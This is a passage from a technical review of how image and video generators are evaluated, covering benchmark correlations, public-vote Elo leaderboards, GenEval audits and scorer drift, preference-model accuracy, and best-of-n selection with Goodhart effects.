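The benchmark reverses three of the nine pairs of neighbours. Each reversal moves two generators by one place, so the squared rank differences add up to 6, and

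$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{10 \times 99} \approx 0.96$$

A benchmark could order closely ranked generators much less accurately than Deng and colleagues' does and still correlate highly with human rankings. If it swapped first with second, third with fourth and so on down the list, it would get all five of those comparisons wrong and still have a correlation of 0.94. The correlation is high because the generators differ widely in quality, and almost any sensible scorer will put Wan 2.5 above LTX-Video. Among the top four generators alone, the actual correlation for Deng and colleagues' benchmark is 0.80. Its reversals are not all near-ties, since people clearly preferred CogVideoX to LTX-Video and the benchmark ranked LTX-Video clearly higher.

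Huang and colleagues tested MSBench more thoroughly, collecting 600 judgments from three annotators on 540 pairs of videos. A Bradley–Terry ranking of the 14 generators, fitted to those judgments, had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark's ranking. To check that the weak generators weren't inflating the figure, they fitted the ranking again using only the judgments among the nine leading generators, and the correlation was again 0.87. On single pairs, however, the benchmark agreed with the annotator only 67.1% of the time. Annotators agreed with each other 77.0% of the time, though that figure comes from just 74 comparisons.

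The top generators' scores can be too close to rank reliably. Seedance 2.0 and MiniMax H3 finished at 79.6 and 78.9, and when Huang and colleagues resampled the scripts, either could come first. *HumanScore* likewise cautions against treating small gaps on its leaderboard as strict rankings. Telling such close generators apart takes many direct comparisons. If people prefer one generator to another 52% of the time, a test at the usual 5% significance level needs about 4,900 votes, excluding ties, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

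## Leaderboards built from public votes

Few research teams can afford to commission the thousands of comparisons needed to rank two generators of similar quality. Voting sites get those comparisons from their visitors. On Arena, formerly LMArena, a visitor types a prompt and two generators each produce an image or a video. The visitor picks the better one before the site reveals which generator made which. A statistical model turns the votes into one rating per generator.

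Early sites collected relatively few votes. GenAI-Arena, a University of Waterloo project covering image generation, image editing and video, gathered about 9,000 in its first seven months. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, started an image arena in 2024 and had more than 45,000 votes when it launched its leaderboard, according to Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena*. By June 3, 2026, Arena had 5,367,560 votes on 66 image generators (Arena, 2026). Its video leaderboard grew faster, from 111,314 votes in January 2026 (LMArena, *Text-to-Video Arena*, 2026) to 983,988 votes on 51 generators on December 1.

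Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led Arena's video leaderboard on that date with a rating of 1,541, which was 27 points above the previous version's. OpenAI models held the top three places in Arena's image category for art prompts on November 29, with GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst first at 1,422.

Artificial Analysis no longer ranks generators by public vote. Its *Text to Image Leaderboard* still used blind votes by users in June 2026, but according to its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the ratings now come from "validated private evaluators" whom the company screens first. The company still runs a public video arena, but its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* excludes those votes from its video ratings.

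### From votes to ratings

Both sites report ratings on the Elo scale, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If generators A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of votes for A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Ban and colleagues put their trained version of FLUX.2-dev on Arena's live leaderboard, where it scored 1,202 against 1,133 for the original. With that 69-point lead, voters would be expected to choose the trained version about 60% of the time, because $1/(1 + 10^{-69/400}) \approx 0.60$. With a 27-point lead, like the one at the top of the video leaderboard, they would be expected to choose the leader 54% of the time, and with a 200-point lead, 76%.

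Elo ratings, like Bradley–Terry scores, have meaning only relative to one another. MiniMax H3, the best open video model, is 85 points behind the leader on Arena, so the leader should win 62% of the votes between them. Arena also lists MiniMax H3 at 95% of the leader's score, but this percentage doesn't measure how close the two models are, since adding 1,000 points to both ratings would raise it to 97% without changing what voters prefer.

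The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry model on another scale, where one unit of Bradley–Terry score equals about 174 Elo points. Chess federations update ratings after each game, so the order of the games affects the ratings. Artificial Analysis instead fits all its votes at once, so two generators can get comparable ratings without being compared directly. If A beats C in 60% of votes and C beats B in 60%, the model puts A 141 points above B and predicts that A will win 69% of votes between them. That inference assumes that quality lies on a single scale. It can fail if, for example, voters compared A with C mostly on portraits and C with B mostly on posters.

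### When two ranks amount to a tie

A rating is an estimate from a sample of votes, so the sites publish a 95% confidence interval with it. In late September 2026, the top three image generators at Artificial Analysis had ratings of 1195, 1189 and 1171, each with a margin of 9 points. If the errors are independent, the margin for the difference between two ratings is

$$\sqrt{9^2 + 9^2} \approx 13$$

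The first two generators are 6 points apart, which is too close to determine from the votes which is better. The second and third are 18 points apart, which is enough to separate them even though their intervals touch at 1180, so requiring that intervals not overlap is too strict a test. Artificial Analysis instead simulates the whole leaderboard many times and reports the range of ranks each generator could hold, which is 1–2 for the first two and 3 for the third.

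Such ties are common at the top. On March 6, 2026, six video generators on Arena, with ratings from 1358 to 1381, each had a range of possible ranks that included first place. Halving the width of a rating's confidence interval takes about four times as many votes. In November, the top two models in Arena's art category were 4 points apart, so the leader would be expected to win 50.6% of votes between them. Detecting a preference that slight in direct comparisons would take roughly 59,000 votes.

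Confidence intervals account only for sampling error. Artificial Analysis warns that its intervals may be slightly too narrow, because it treats votes by the same evaluator or on the same prompt as independent. Confidence intervals also leave out changes in who votes and what they ask for. In April 2026, Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT Image 2 more than 240 points ahead on Arena, which implies winning 80% of votes against the runner-up. By June 3, OpenAI's leading entry, presumably the same model, was 104 points ahead of a new entry from Reve and 115 ahead of Google's best. Sampling error of a few points cannot explain a drop that large, so an early lead is a poor guide to a generator's later standing.

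### What votes capture and what they blur

Public votes come from people who want a particular image, and leaderboards keep collecting them as prompts and generators change. Fixed benchmarks become outdated faster. On DPG-Bench, a set of long machine-written prompts, ten of eleven leading generators tested in 2026 scored between 0.947 and 0.970 out of 1, too close to rank usefully.

The same openness lets in prompts that are useless for comparing generators. Arena analysed more than four million image prompts and found requests for text-only résumés, for videos, and for edits to pictures that the user had not uploaded. It removed about 15% of prompts and recomputed the ratings. Strong generators moved up and weak ones moved down, as expected if votes on the removed prompts were nearly random. Suppose a generator wins 65% of votes against a rival on sensible prompts, a lead of 108 points.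 If 15% of all prompts are meaningless and their votes split evenly, its overall share falls to 62.75% and its lead to 91 points.

Careless voters compress ratings in the same way, but they rarely reverse a ranking. Artificial Analysis tries to limit careless votes by requiring voters to spend a minimum time with each output. A taste that most voters share is a more serious problem, because it pushes ratings in one direction however many people vote. Voters are also self-selected. In January 2026, LMArena's video voters took part through a server on the chat service Discord, and people who spend time comparing generators there may not share the tastes of a design agency's clients.

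An overall rating also depends on the mix of prompts. About 43% of Arena's prompts ask for photorealistic or cinematic images and about 10% for 3D work, so photorealism counts for more than 3D work. In January 2026, Qwen-Image-2512 ranked 13th overall but sixth for portraits. If visitors asked for more portraits, its overall rank could rise without any change to the model.

Artificial Analysis gives equal weight to each of ten uses, such as advertising or film, and each of nine capabilities, such as lettering or physics. Equal weighting is itself a choice, since few users care about all nine capabilities equally. The company replaces some of its prompts every month, partly by flagging those on which the higher-rated generator wins no more often than chance. This removes uninformative prompts, but it can also remove prompts on which lower-rated generators are unusually good, because their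 wins may offset the expected wins of higher-rated generators.

### How far two leaderboards agree

Ban and colleagues list Arena's ratings for several well-known generators as of September 4, 2026, a few weeks before the date of the Artificial Analysis figures. The two scales have different zero points, so the table gives each generator's lead over FLUX.2-dev.

| Generator | Lead on Arena | Lead on Artificial Analysis |
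|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 128 | 124 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 125 | 79 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 99 | 100 |
| Ideogram 4.0 (Quality) | 71 | 11 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro | 58 | 29 |
| Grok Imagine Image | 38 | 20 |
| Cosmos3-Super (agentic) | 35 | −7 |
| FLUX.2 max | 29 | 21 |

With FLUX.2-dev included, the rank correlation is 0.78. Both sites have the same three generators on top, and their ratings agree closely on the two Nano Banana models. They disagree about Ideogram 4.0, which would be expected to win 46% of votes against Nano Banana Pro based on Arena's ratings, but 37% based on Artificial Analysis's. Sampling error is too small to explain this difference. The two sites use different prompts and evaluators, and Artificial Analysis shows its evaluators short hints about what each prompt tests, which may lead them to give less weight to how attractive an image looks.

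On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 tied with GPT Image 1.5 in June, when the public voted, but was 85 points behind it in September, after the move to private evaluators. GPT Image 2's lead over GPT Image 1.5 hardly changed, from 74 points to 66. The change of evaluators may have hurt HiDream's model, but the prompts also changed, and the model had joined the leaderboard less than a month before the June ratings.

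### Votes against checklists

A voter can choose the prettier image even if it leaves out half of what the prompt asked for. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this affects rankings, using 310 difficult prompts written by Arena users and averaging about 430 words. A Gemini model split each prompt into about 30 yes/no questions, and another Gemini model answered them for images from eleven generators. As in the Davidsonian Scene Graph, if the answer to a question was "no", every question that depended on it was also marked as failed.

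Across the eleven generators, the rank correlation between Arena and the checklist is about 0.65, or 0.79 without Recraft V4. Recraft V4 ranked 29th on Arena but fourth of the eleven on the checklist. HunyuanImage 3.0 ranked higher on Arena, at 15th, but came tenth on the checklist. *Arena-T2I Hard* calls public rank a weak proxy for prompt-following and suggests that people sometimes put looks first.

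Visual appeal may not be the whole explanation, because the prompts differ too. A generator could follow ordinary requests well and still fail to follow a 430-word one. Separating the two causes would require votes and checklist scores for the same images. The choice of question writer matters less. When GPT-5.4 wrote the questions instead, no generator moved by more than one place, although a Gemini model still answered them and a Gemini generator still ranked first.

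*GenOlympiad*, from October 2026, gives a more favourable picture of votes. Hu and colleagues compared its scores for difficult, checkable prompts with ratings from three voting sites: the image arenas of Artificial Analysis and LMArena, and Design Arena. They had not designed the benchmark to match votes, but its scores correlated strongly with the ratings from all three sites. The main exception was Nano Banana Pro, which had the best GenOlympiad score of any image model but ranked only in the middle on all three sites.

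As with RBench, much of that agreement comes from the wide range of generators. GenOlympiad's partial-credit scores have a rank correlation of 0.91 with Artificial Analysis' September ratings across 17 generators, ten closed and seven open. Among the ten closed generators, which include all the strongest ones, the correlation is 0.64. Nano Banana Pro scored 40.0 on GenOlympiad and GPT-Image-2.5 scored 29.6, but evaluators at Artificial Analysis preferred GPT-Image-2.5 by 95 points.

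Hu and colleagues found an even clearer split between accuracy and appearance in language models that draw by writing code. GPT-6 Astra met every hard requirement on 40.5% of the prompts it was scored on, compared with 23.9% for Nano Banana Pro. But a GPT-4.1 judge rated the appearance of GPT-6 Astra's pictures 4.61 out of 10, compared with 5.08 for Nano Banana Pro and 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

### Private testing and unequal access

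A high rank is valuable to developers. Microsoft AI put its model's rank in the headline of its launch announcement, *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026). The best-known evidence that developers can exploit the ranking system comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues, several of them at Cohere, a company whose models Arena ranks. The paper concerns chatbots, not image or video generators.

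Singh and colleagues found that Arena let some companies test many unreleased versions in private and publish only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's chatbot votes, while 83 open models together had received about 30%. A company can use this data to train its models on the kinds of prompts that Arena users write. Singh and colleagues also alleged that Arena had quietly stopped showing many models to voters.

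Arena disputed several of the figures. It replied that any developer could submit models for testing, that it published scores only for models the public could use, and that testing several versions helps developers find the one people like best. It also objected to a simulation in the paper that treated the versions as equally good, arguing that picking the best of several different models brings a real improvement.

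If a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and each rating has a margin of error of 13 points, the highest rating will exceed the true one by about 13 points on average, purely by luck. If the versions really differ, the winner is probably better as well as overrated. Luck inflates the rating most on launch day, and that is the rating that goes into the announcement. New votes after release shrink the error, and adding ten times as many votes to the originals would reduce it to about one point.

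There is less evidence about images and videos. HappyHorse-1.0 reached the top of Artificial Analysis' video arena as an anonymous entry, and Reka's *Where models stand* records that Alibaba later confirmed it had made the model. When entries are anonymous, outsiders can't tell how many others a company has tried and withdrawn, although the votes themselves aren't biased because voting is blind.

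Votes are also spread unevenly across the image leaderboard. In Arena's June table, Google had 8 of the 66 generators but 30% of all appearances in votes. One of its models had 782,746 votes, while a recent Recraft model had 2,509. Older and more popular models collect more votes, so this is not evidence of favouritism, but it does make some ratings much less certain than others. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) directs readers to a public list of retired models on GitHub.

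### Arena as referee and competitor

Arena also uses its votes to train preference models, then uses those models to train generators that it enters on its own leaderboard. Ban and colleagues, most of whom work for Arena, tested two trained versions of FLUX.2-dev there and reported both scores, 1,190 and 1,202. The second version produced the 69-point gain over the original, which is far larger than the margin of error. Their version of Ideogram 4.0 scored 1,224, higher than every open model on the leaderboard, including the original Ideogram 4.0 at 1,204.

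Arena has a conflict of interest because it decides which prompts to filter out, how often each generator appears and which votes count, and it now has entries that those decisions affect. It also holds millions of votes, and rival developers cannot see all of them. The votes were blind, so visitors could not have favoured Arena's entries on purpose. Arena says it has more than 10 million monthly users and revenue running at $100 million a year.

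A generator trained on Arena voters' preferences, using prompts from Arena's users, should do well in Arena's votes. The 69 points therefore measure improvement among Arena's voters and may overstate it for other people. Ratings from Artificial Analysis' evaluators or a checklist not used in training would be a more independent test.

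## Repeated audits: scorers lose accuracy as generators change

Developers usually test a scorer against human judgments once, on images from the generators available at the time, and other researchers then rely on the result for years. An audit repeats the test by running the old scorer on outputs from current generators and comparing its scores with human judgments of the same outputs. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) audited one of the most widely used image benchmarks this way in *GenEval 2*. They found that a fixed scorer agreed less with human judgments as the images it scored changed, which they call benchmark drift.

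### How GenEval checks an image

GenEval (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tests whether a generator can follow simple prompts such as "a photo of two backpacks". It has 553 prompts in six categories: one object, two objects, counting, colour, position, and colour attribution, which means giving each of two objects its own colour. All the objects come from COCO's labelled classes.

An object detector trained on COCO photographs first looks for the requested objects. To check colour, the procedure masks the background around an object and uses CLIP to pick the closest colour name. To check position, a program compares the coordinates of the two objects' bounding boxes. Each image passes or fails, and the overall score is the plain average of the six category accuracies (*UniEvo-VL*, 2026).

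GenEval had known weaknesses from the start. For example, an image of a suitcase correctly placed under a table can fail because the two objects' bounding boxes overlap too much. Even so, its results at release matched human judgments on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the annotators were unanimous. The papers that introduced Stable Diffusion 3, Bagel and Qwen-Image all used it as a main test.

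### The 2025 audit

Kamath and colleagues ran eight generators on all 553 prompts, then ran six of them again on longer, rewritten versions. Three annotators judged each image, for a total of 23,226 judgments. They answered separate yes/no questions about whether the image matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed, so an image with malformed objects could still count as a match. The study scored images only on the prompt-match question, by majority vote, and all three annotators agreed on 85.1% of images.

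The table covers the runs without rewriting. The gap is the human score minus GenEval's, calculated before rounding. The last column is calculated as explained below.

| Generator | GenEval | People | Gap | Gap expected from a constant 17% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
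| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 14.7 |

GenEval scores were within about three points of human ratings for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. An error that large can easily change a ranking, since papers often report gains of two or three points on this benchmark. Qwen-Image beats Gemini by 6.0 points on GenEval, while people put Gemini 0.7 points ahead. That is a difference of about four images out of 553, so the two are effectively tied. The error is more serious for Bagel, which scores 3.4 points above Gemini on GenEval but 5.4 points below it in human ratings. The rank correlation across all eight generators is still 0.90, partly because, as with RBench, they vary widely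 in quality.

This drift makes newer generators look worse than they are, and it can happen even when nobody has optimised for the score. It can lead a developer to reject the better generator, or to prefer one whose pictures happen to look like COCO photographs. Reward hacking, by contrast, raises a score without improving the images, and it requires someone to select or train for that score.

#### Why the gap grew

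Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing gap to a change in what generated images look like. In COCO, toothbrushes mostly appear in bathrooms and in people's hands. When Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird. The detector also failed to find the dining table in another Bagel image, perhaps because tables in COCO usually have chairs or people around them.

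But a scorer that had not become any worse on single images could produce a similar pattern. Suppose GenEval misjudges 17% of images, as it did at release, and is equally likely to fail a correct image and to pass an incorrect one. If people accept a share $h$ of a generator's images, then

$$\text{gap} = 0.17\,h - 0.17\,(1 - h) = 0.17\,(2h - 1)$$

The two kinds of error cancel out when about half the images are correct, but when 93% are correct, few bad images are left to pass by mistake, so nearly every error lowers the score. This simple model, which assumes no drift, predicts a gap of 14.7 points for Gemini and comes fairly close for several other generators. Much of the gap's growth may therefore come from generators getting better rather than from their images looking less like COCO.

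The model predicts almost the same gap for Qwen-Image and Gemini, but their actual gaps differ by 6.7 points, so the errors must also depend on the generator. GenEval's totals no longer match people's, whichever cause matters more, and separating the two would take error rates on individual images for each generator.

*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to re-examine 227 individual images that GenEval had failed, all from the paper's own image-correction system. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. GenEval had failed one image of a blue carrot, reporting that it found no carrot. The re-examination was done by a model rather than by people, and checking only rejected images cannot show how many bad images GenEval passed.

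#### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best generators get nearly everything right and it can no longer separate them. GenEval was saturated, but its scoring errors hid this. Many generators now work from a rewritten prompt, in which a language model has expanded a short request into a detailed description. With rewriting, people accepted between 94.8% and 96.7% of the images from FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini, while the same four scored between 79.6 and 87.2 on GenEval.

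People rejected only 3.3% of Gemini's images, although its GenEval score with rewriting was 82.1, about 18 points below the maximum. Most of the remaining gain would therefore have come from satisfying the detector on images that people already accepted.

Researchers kept using the benchmark after the audit. Five months later, *Mamoda2.5* (2026), which introduces a new generator, relied on it for text-to-image results. By October 2026, reported scores were also near the maximum. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back to Move Forward*, reached 98.4 with a system that checks and edits its own images.

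### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 as a replacement. Its prompts are still simple and templated, but they combine more elements. The 800 prompts draw on 40 objects (half of them from outside COCO), 18 attributes, nine relations and the numbers two to seven. Each object, attribute, relation or number in a prompt counts as one "atom", so "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. The benchmark has 100 prompts for each length from three to ten atoms.

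For half of the benchmark, annotators marked which atoms of the prompt each image got right, and an image counted as correct only if it got all of them right. The best result at release came from Qwen-Image with rewriting, which got 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. If each atom had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, a generator would get 38% of whole prompts right. The low whole-prompt score therefore reflects the number of atoms in each prompt more than any special difficulty in combining them.

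The automated scorer for GenEval 2 is Soft-TIFA. Like TIFA, it asks a vision-language model one question per requirement, but the questions come from the same templates as the prompts, so none can go missing. Like VQAScore, it uses the probability of the right answer rather than the answer itself. With probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ for a prompt's $N$ atoms, it has two versions:

$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \text{GM} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

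The arithmetic mean (AM) of the answer probabilities estimates the share of atoms that are right, while the geometric mean (GM) is meant to track whether all of them are. FLUX.1-dev drew the wrong number of both bicycles and cows for the seven-atom prompt. The answers for those two counts had probabilities near zero and the other five had probabilities of about 0.99, which gave an AM of 0.71 and a GM of 0.01.

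#### Agreement with people

Kamath and colleagues compared scorers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. With Qwen3-VL-8B answering the questions, the GM version reached 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. Most of the lead over VQAScore comes from images made with rewritten prompts. Without rewriting, the GM version reached 94.2% and VQAScore 93.5%.

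These numbers probably overstate how well all three scorers perform. Gemini completed 58% of the three-atom prompts and 4% of the ten-atom ones, so a scorer that only counted the atoms in each prompt would do much better than chance.

A metric with a high AUROC can also give scores that are too high or too low overall. For Gemini without rewriting, the average GM was 44.6, while people judged 31.0% of its images fully correct. This error of 13.6 points is nearly as large as GenEval's, in the opposite direction. It arises partly because the GM differs from the chance that every atom is right. If each of seven answers has a 0.9 probability of being right, the GM is 0.9, but the chance that all seven are right is 0.48, assuming independence. The AM is better calibrated. For Gemini it was 82.8, while people judged 84.4% of atoms correct.

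Soft-TIFA scores images far lower than people do when the prompt includes an action such as chasing or jumping over. On these prompts, FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini averaged 65.0 from people and 31.4 from Soft-TIFA.

#### Do small questions drift less?

Kamath and colleagues argue that Soft-TIFA should stay accurate for longer than VQAScore, because changes in how images look may affect a question about one detail less than a question about the whole prompt. They tested this by running both methods with older question-answering models. VQAScore was less accurate on generators released after its question-answering model, and Soft-TIFA's accuracy dropped less.

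| Question-answering model | Released | VQAScore AUROC | Soft-TIFA GM AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 88.1% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 92.4% | 94.5% |

This is better evidence of drift than the GenEval totals, because AUROC does not depend directly on how many images are correct. But newer generators may make subtler mistakes, which would be harder to catch even if the style of images never changed. All eight generators also came out before Qwen3-VL, so this test does not show how well the recommended version scores images from generators newer than itself.

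Like Soft-TIFA, GenEval breaks a prompt into small checks, such as whether there is a toothbrush, but its detector got those wrong. Soft-TIFA's advantage must therefore depend partly on a model trained on many more kinds of images than COCO contains. Kamath and colleagues expect that a large enough change in images could cause Soft-TIFA to drift too.

### GenEval 2 in 2026

Scores have risen quickly. Wang and colleagues list Google's Nano Banana 2 at a GM of 63.4 from a single attempt, up from 44.6 for the first Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image). Systems that check and correct their images score higher still. Mun and colleagues raised a small FLUX.2 model from 34.2 to 71.5, and Wang and colleagues raised Qwen-Image-2512 from 29.0 to 84.3 with at most five generation or editing steps per prompt.

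Wang and colleagues' system scores every attempt with Soft-TIFA, using the same Qwen3-VL-8B model as the official benchmark, and submits the attempt with the highest GM. When they rescored the submitted images with the official evaluator, the results were virtually identical, so the 84.3 includes any attempt that won because Qwen3-VL-8B scored it too high.

Mun and colleagues used separate detectors to guide their corrections, then evaluated the images with both an automated score and human volunteers. On DrawBench, a Soft-TIFA-style score rose from 65.3 for the unaided generator to 77.6 for their system. In a blind comparison, volunteers preferred the corrected images for prompt match 54.1% of the time, with ties counted as half, but this preference was not statistically significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons. The volunteers barely noticed a difference that raised the automated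 score by 12 points, though people might notice more of a difference on GenEval 2, because DrawBench's prompts are looser.

Soft-TIFA also checks only what the prompt mentions. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) told a vision-language model to add warm sunset light to every scene, then trained generators on its corrections. After training with one common method, Qwen-Image-2512 produced sunset light in more than 80% of its test images, yet its GM rose from 31.8 to 37.6. *DynEval* (2026) scores image quality alongside prompt match, which would catch some unwanted changes but could miss sunset light that is well rendered.

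Scores also depend on the choice of judge. On the 400 prompts that Li and colleagues held back for testing, the untrained Qwen-Image-2512 scored 33.9 with the official judge and 50.4 with an InternVL model. This 16.5-point difference is larger than the gap between most competing generators.

Some published tables mix human and automated results. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the first Nano Banana's verb score of 86.7 matches the human score from the original study, while Nano Banana 2's 56.1 appears to come from the automated scorer, which is known to score verbs too low. The apparent steep decline may therefore reflect the change in scoring method. The GM column is safer to compare because it is automated for both models.

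The results for Qwen-Image-2512 are harder to interpret. It scores 74.0 on GenEval, against 87.0 for the older Qwen-Image, yet professional annotators in *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) rated its match to the prompt 5.62 out of 10 and the older model's 3.04. This could be drift, but the two GenEval scores come from different papers and may differ in prompt rewriting. The newer model also scores lower on GenEval 2, with 29.0 against 33.8. It may be better at the varied prompts the annotators saw but no better at producing the requested number of objects.

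### Accuracy on older and newer preference datasets

Preference models seem to lose accuracy over time too. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares nine scorers on four sets of human choices, including HPDv2 (2023) and HPDv3 (2025), which has images from newer generators. The paper's own scorer, also called DiT-Reward, is built from an image generator. The table gives pairwise accuracy for seven of the nine scorers.

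| Scorer | ImageReward data | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | Change, HPDv2 to HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% | −16.5 |
| Aesthetic Score Predictor | 57.4% | 56.8% | 76.8% | 59.9% | −16.9 |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% | −15.4 |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% | −14.2 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% | −18.0 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 65.1% | 85.4% | 76.9% | −8.5 |
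| DiT-Reward | 67.0% | 66.7% | 85.6% | 77.6% | −8.0 |

From HPDv2 to HPDv3, HPSv2's accuracy falls from 83.3% to 65.3% and PickScore's from 79.8% to 65.6%. The drop seems to happen because HPDv2 is unusually easy, which fits its lopsided pairs, such as those with GLIDE. On ImageReward's pairs (first column), which contain only old Stable Diffusion images, HPSv2 is right 65.7% of the time, about the same as on HPDv3, and PickScore does worse than on HPDv3. This suggests that the drop doesn't reflect an inability to judge modern images.

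HPSv3 was trained on pairs from both HPDv2 and HPDv3, so unfamiliar images can't account for much of its 8.5-point drop. The drop probably comes from closer or more contested pairs in HPDv3. Results from general VLM judges also support this explanation, though less strongly. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people on 70.3% of pairs from PickScore's dataset and 65.6% of those from HPSv3's.

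Scorers also have an advantage on their own datasets. PickScore is the most accurate of the nine on Pick-a-Pic, by 3.8 points, but fifth on HPDv2. HPSv2 beats PickScore by 3.5 points on HPDv2, the dataset HPSv2 comes from, but trails it slightly on HPDv3. So nearly four points of HPSv2's fall in accuracy may come from losing this advantage rather than from failing on new images.

Truncated text may also have contributed to CLIP's fall to 48.6%, slightly below chance. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens of text, and HPDv3 includes machine-written photo captions. If many of these captions exceed the limit, CLIP would score those images against incomplete descriptions. PickScore and HPSv2 would have the same problem, since both are built on CLIP.

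Newer images may still affect scorers' accuracy. HPSv3 is only 2.1 points more accurate than HPSv2 on HPDv2 but 11.6 points more accurate on HPDv3. Training on recent images could explain the larger lead, but so could HPSv3's more capable base model or the fact that HPDv3 is its own dataset. The GenEval audit kept the prompts, the question and the raters' instructions the same for every generator, whereas all of these change between HPDv2 and HPDv3. A comparable audit of preference models would have the same people judge old and new images for the same prompts, using pairs matched for how much raters agree on them.

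## Choosing the highest-scoring image: theory and experiment

The audits tested scorers on images that nobody had chosen for their scores. Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of n images generated for one prompt. It needs no access to the generator's weights, so it works with models available only through an API. How much it helps depends on how score and quality are related among the images for a single prompt.

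### The expected gain

Take all the images that a generator could make for one prompt, and measure each image's score $s$ and quality $q$ in standard deviations from their averages. If $s$ and $q$ are jointly normal with correlation $r$, then

$$q = r\,s + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\;e$$

where $e$ is normal noise with mean 0, independent of $s$. Keeping the highest-scoring image raises $s$ but has no effect on $e$, which still averages zero. With $m_n$ for the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution,

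$$E[q \text{ of the kept image}] = r\, m_n$$

A perfect selector chooses by true quality, so its $r$ is 1 and it gains $m_n$. An imperfect scorer gets a fraction $r$ of that gain, whatever the number of images. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates exact values of $m_n$, and the last column below shows them multiplied by 0.4.

| Images per prompt | Gain of a perfect selector ($m_n$) | Gain when $r = 0.4$ |
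|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| 9 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 |

Returns diminish quickly. Generating 64 images instead of nine takes seven times as much compute and, at $r = 0.4$, adds about a third of a standard deviation. Raising $r$ from 0.4 to 0.6 with nine images would do nearly as well, for a total gain of 0.89 standard deviations.

The score of the kept image rises by $m_n$ while its quality rises by only $r\,m_n$, so the score overstates the gain by a factor of $1/r$. With nine images and $r = 0.4$, the score rises by 1.49 standard deviations and quality by 0.59, which means the improvement appears 2.5 times as large as it is.

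Win rates judged by the same scorer are even less informative. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best of $n$ outputs beats a fresh output at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time on the score used to select it. For nine images the limit is 90%, and a scorer that assigned random scores would also reach it. In the normal model with $r = 0.4$, the selected image would be better than a random one about 67% of the time.

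The $r$ in these formulas is the correlation among images for the same prompt. It is usually lower than the correlation across a whole benchmark, which also rises when a scorer gives lower scores to images for harder prompts.

### How selection goes wrong

In the normal model, the score promises too much but quality never falls as $n$ grows. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call this regressional Goodhart, a term from a classification of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. If the score is true quality plus independent normal noise, on the same scale, the share of any rise in score that reflects quality is

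$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}} = r^2$$

The rest comes from noise in the score. The real share is $r^2$ rather than $r$ because the noise also widens the spread of the raw scores. A developer with some human ratings can estimate the real share and discount the score accordingly.

#### Errors with heavy tails

Discounting fails when a few errors are enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. Let the score be quality $v$ plus an independent error $x$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, considered outputs whose score exceeds a threshold $t$ and proved that, if the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail,

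$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[v \mid v + x \ge t] = E[v]$$

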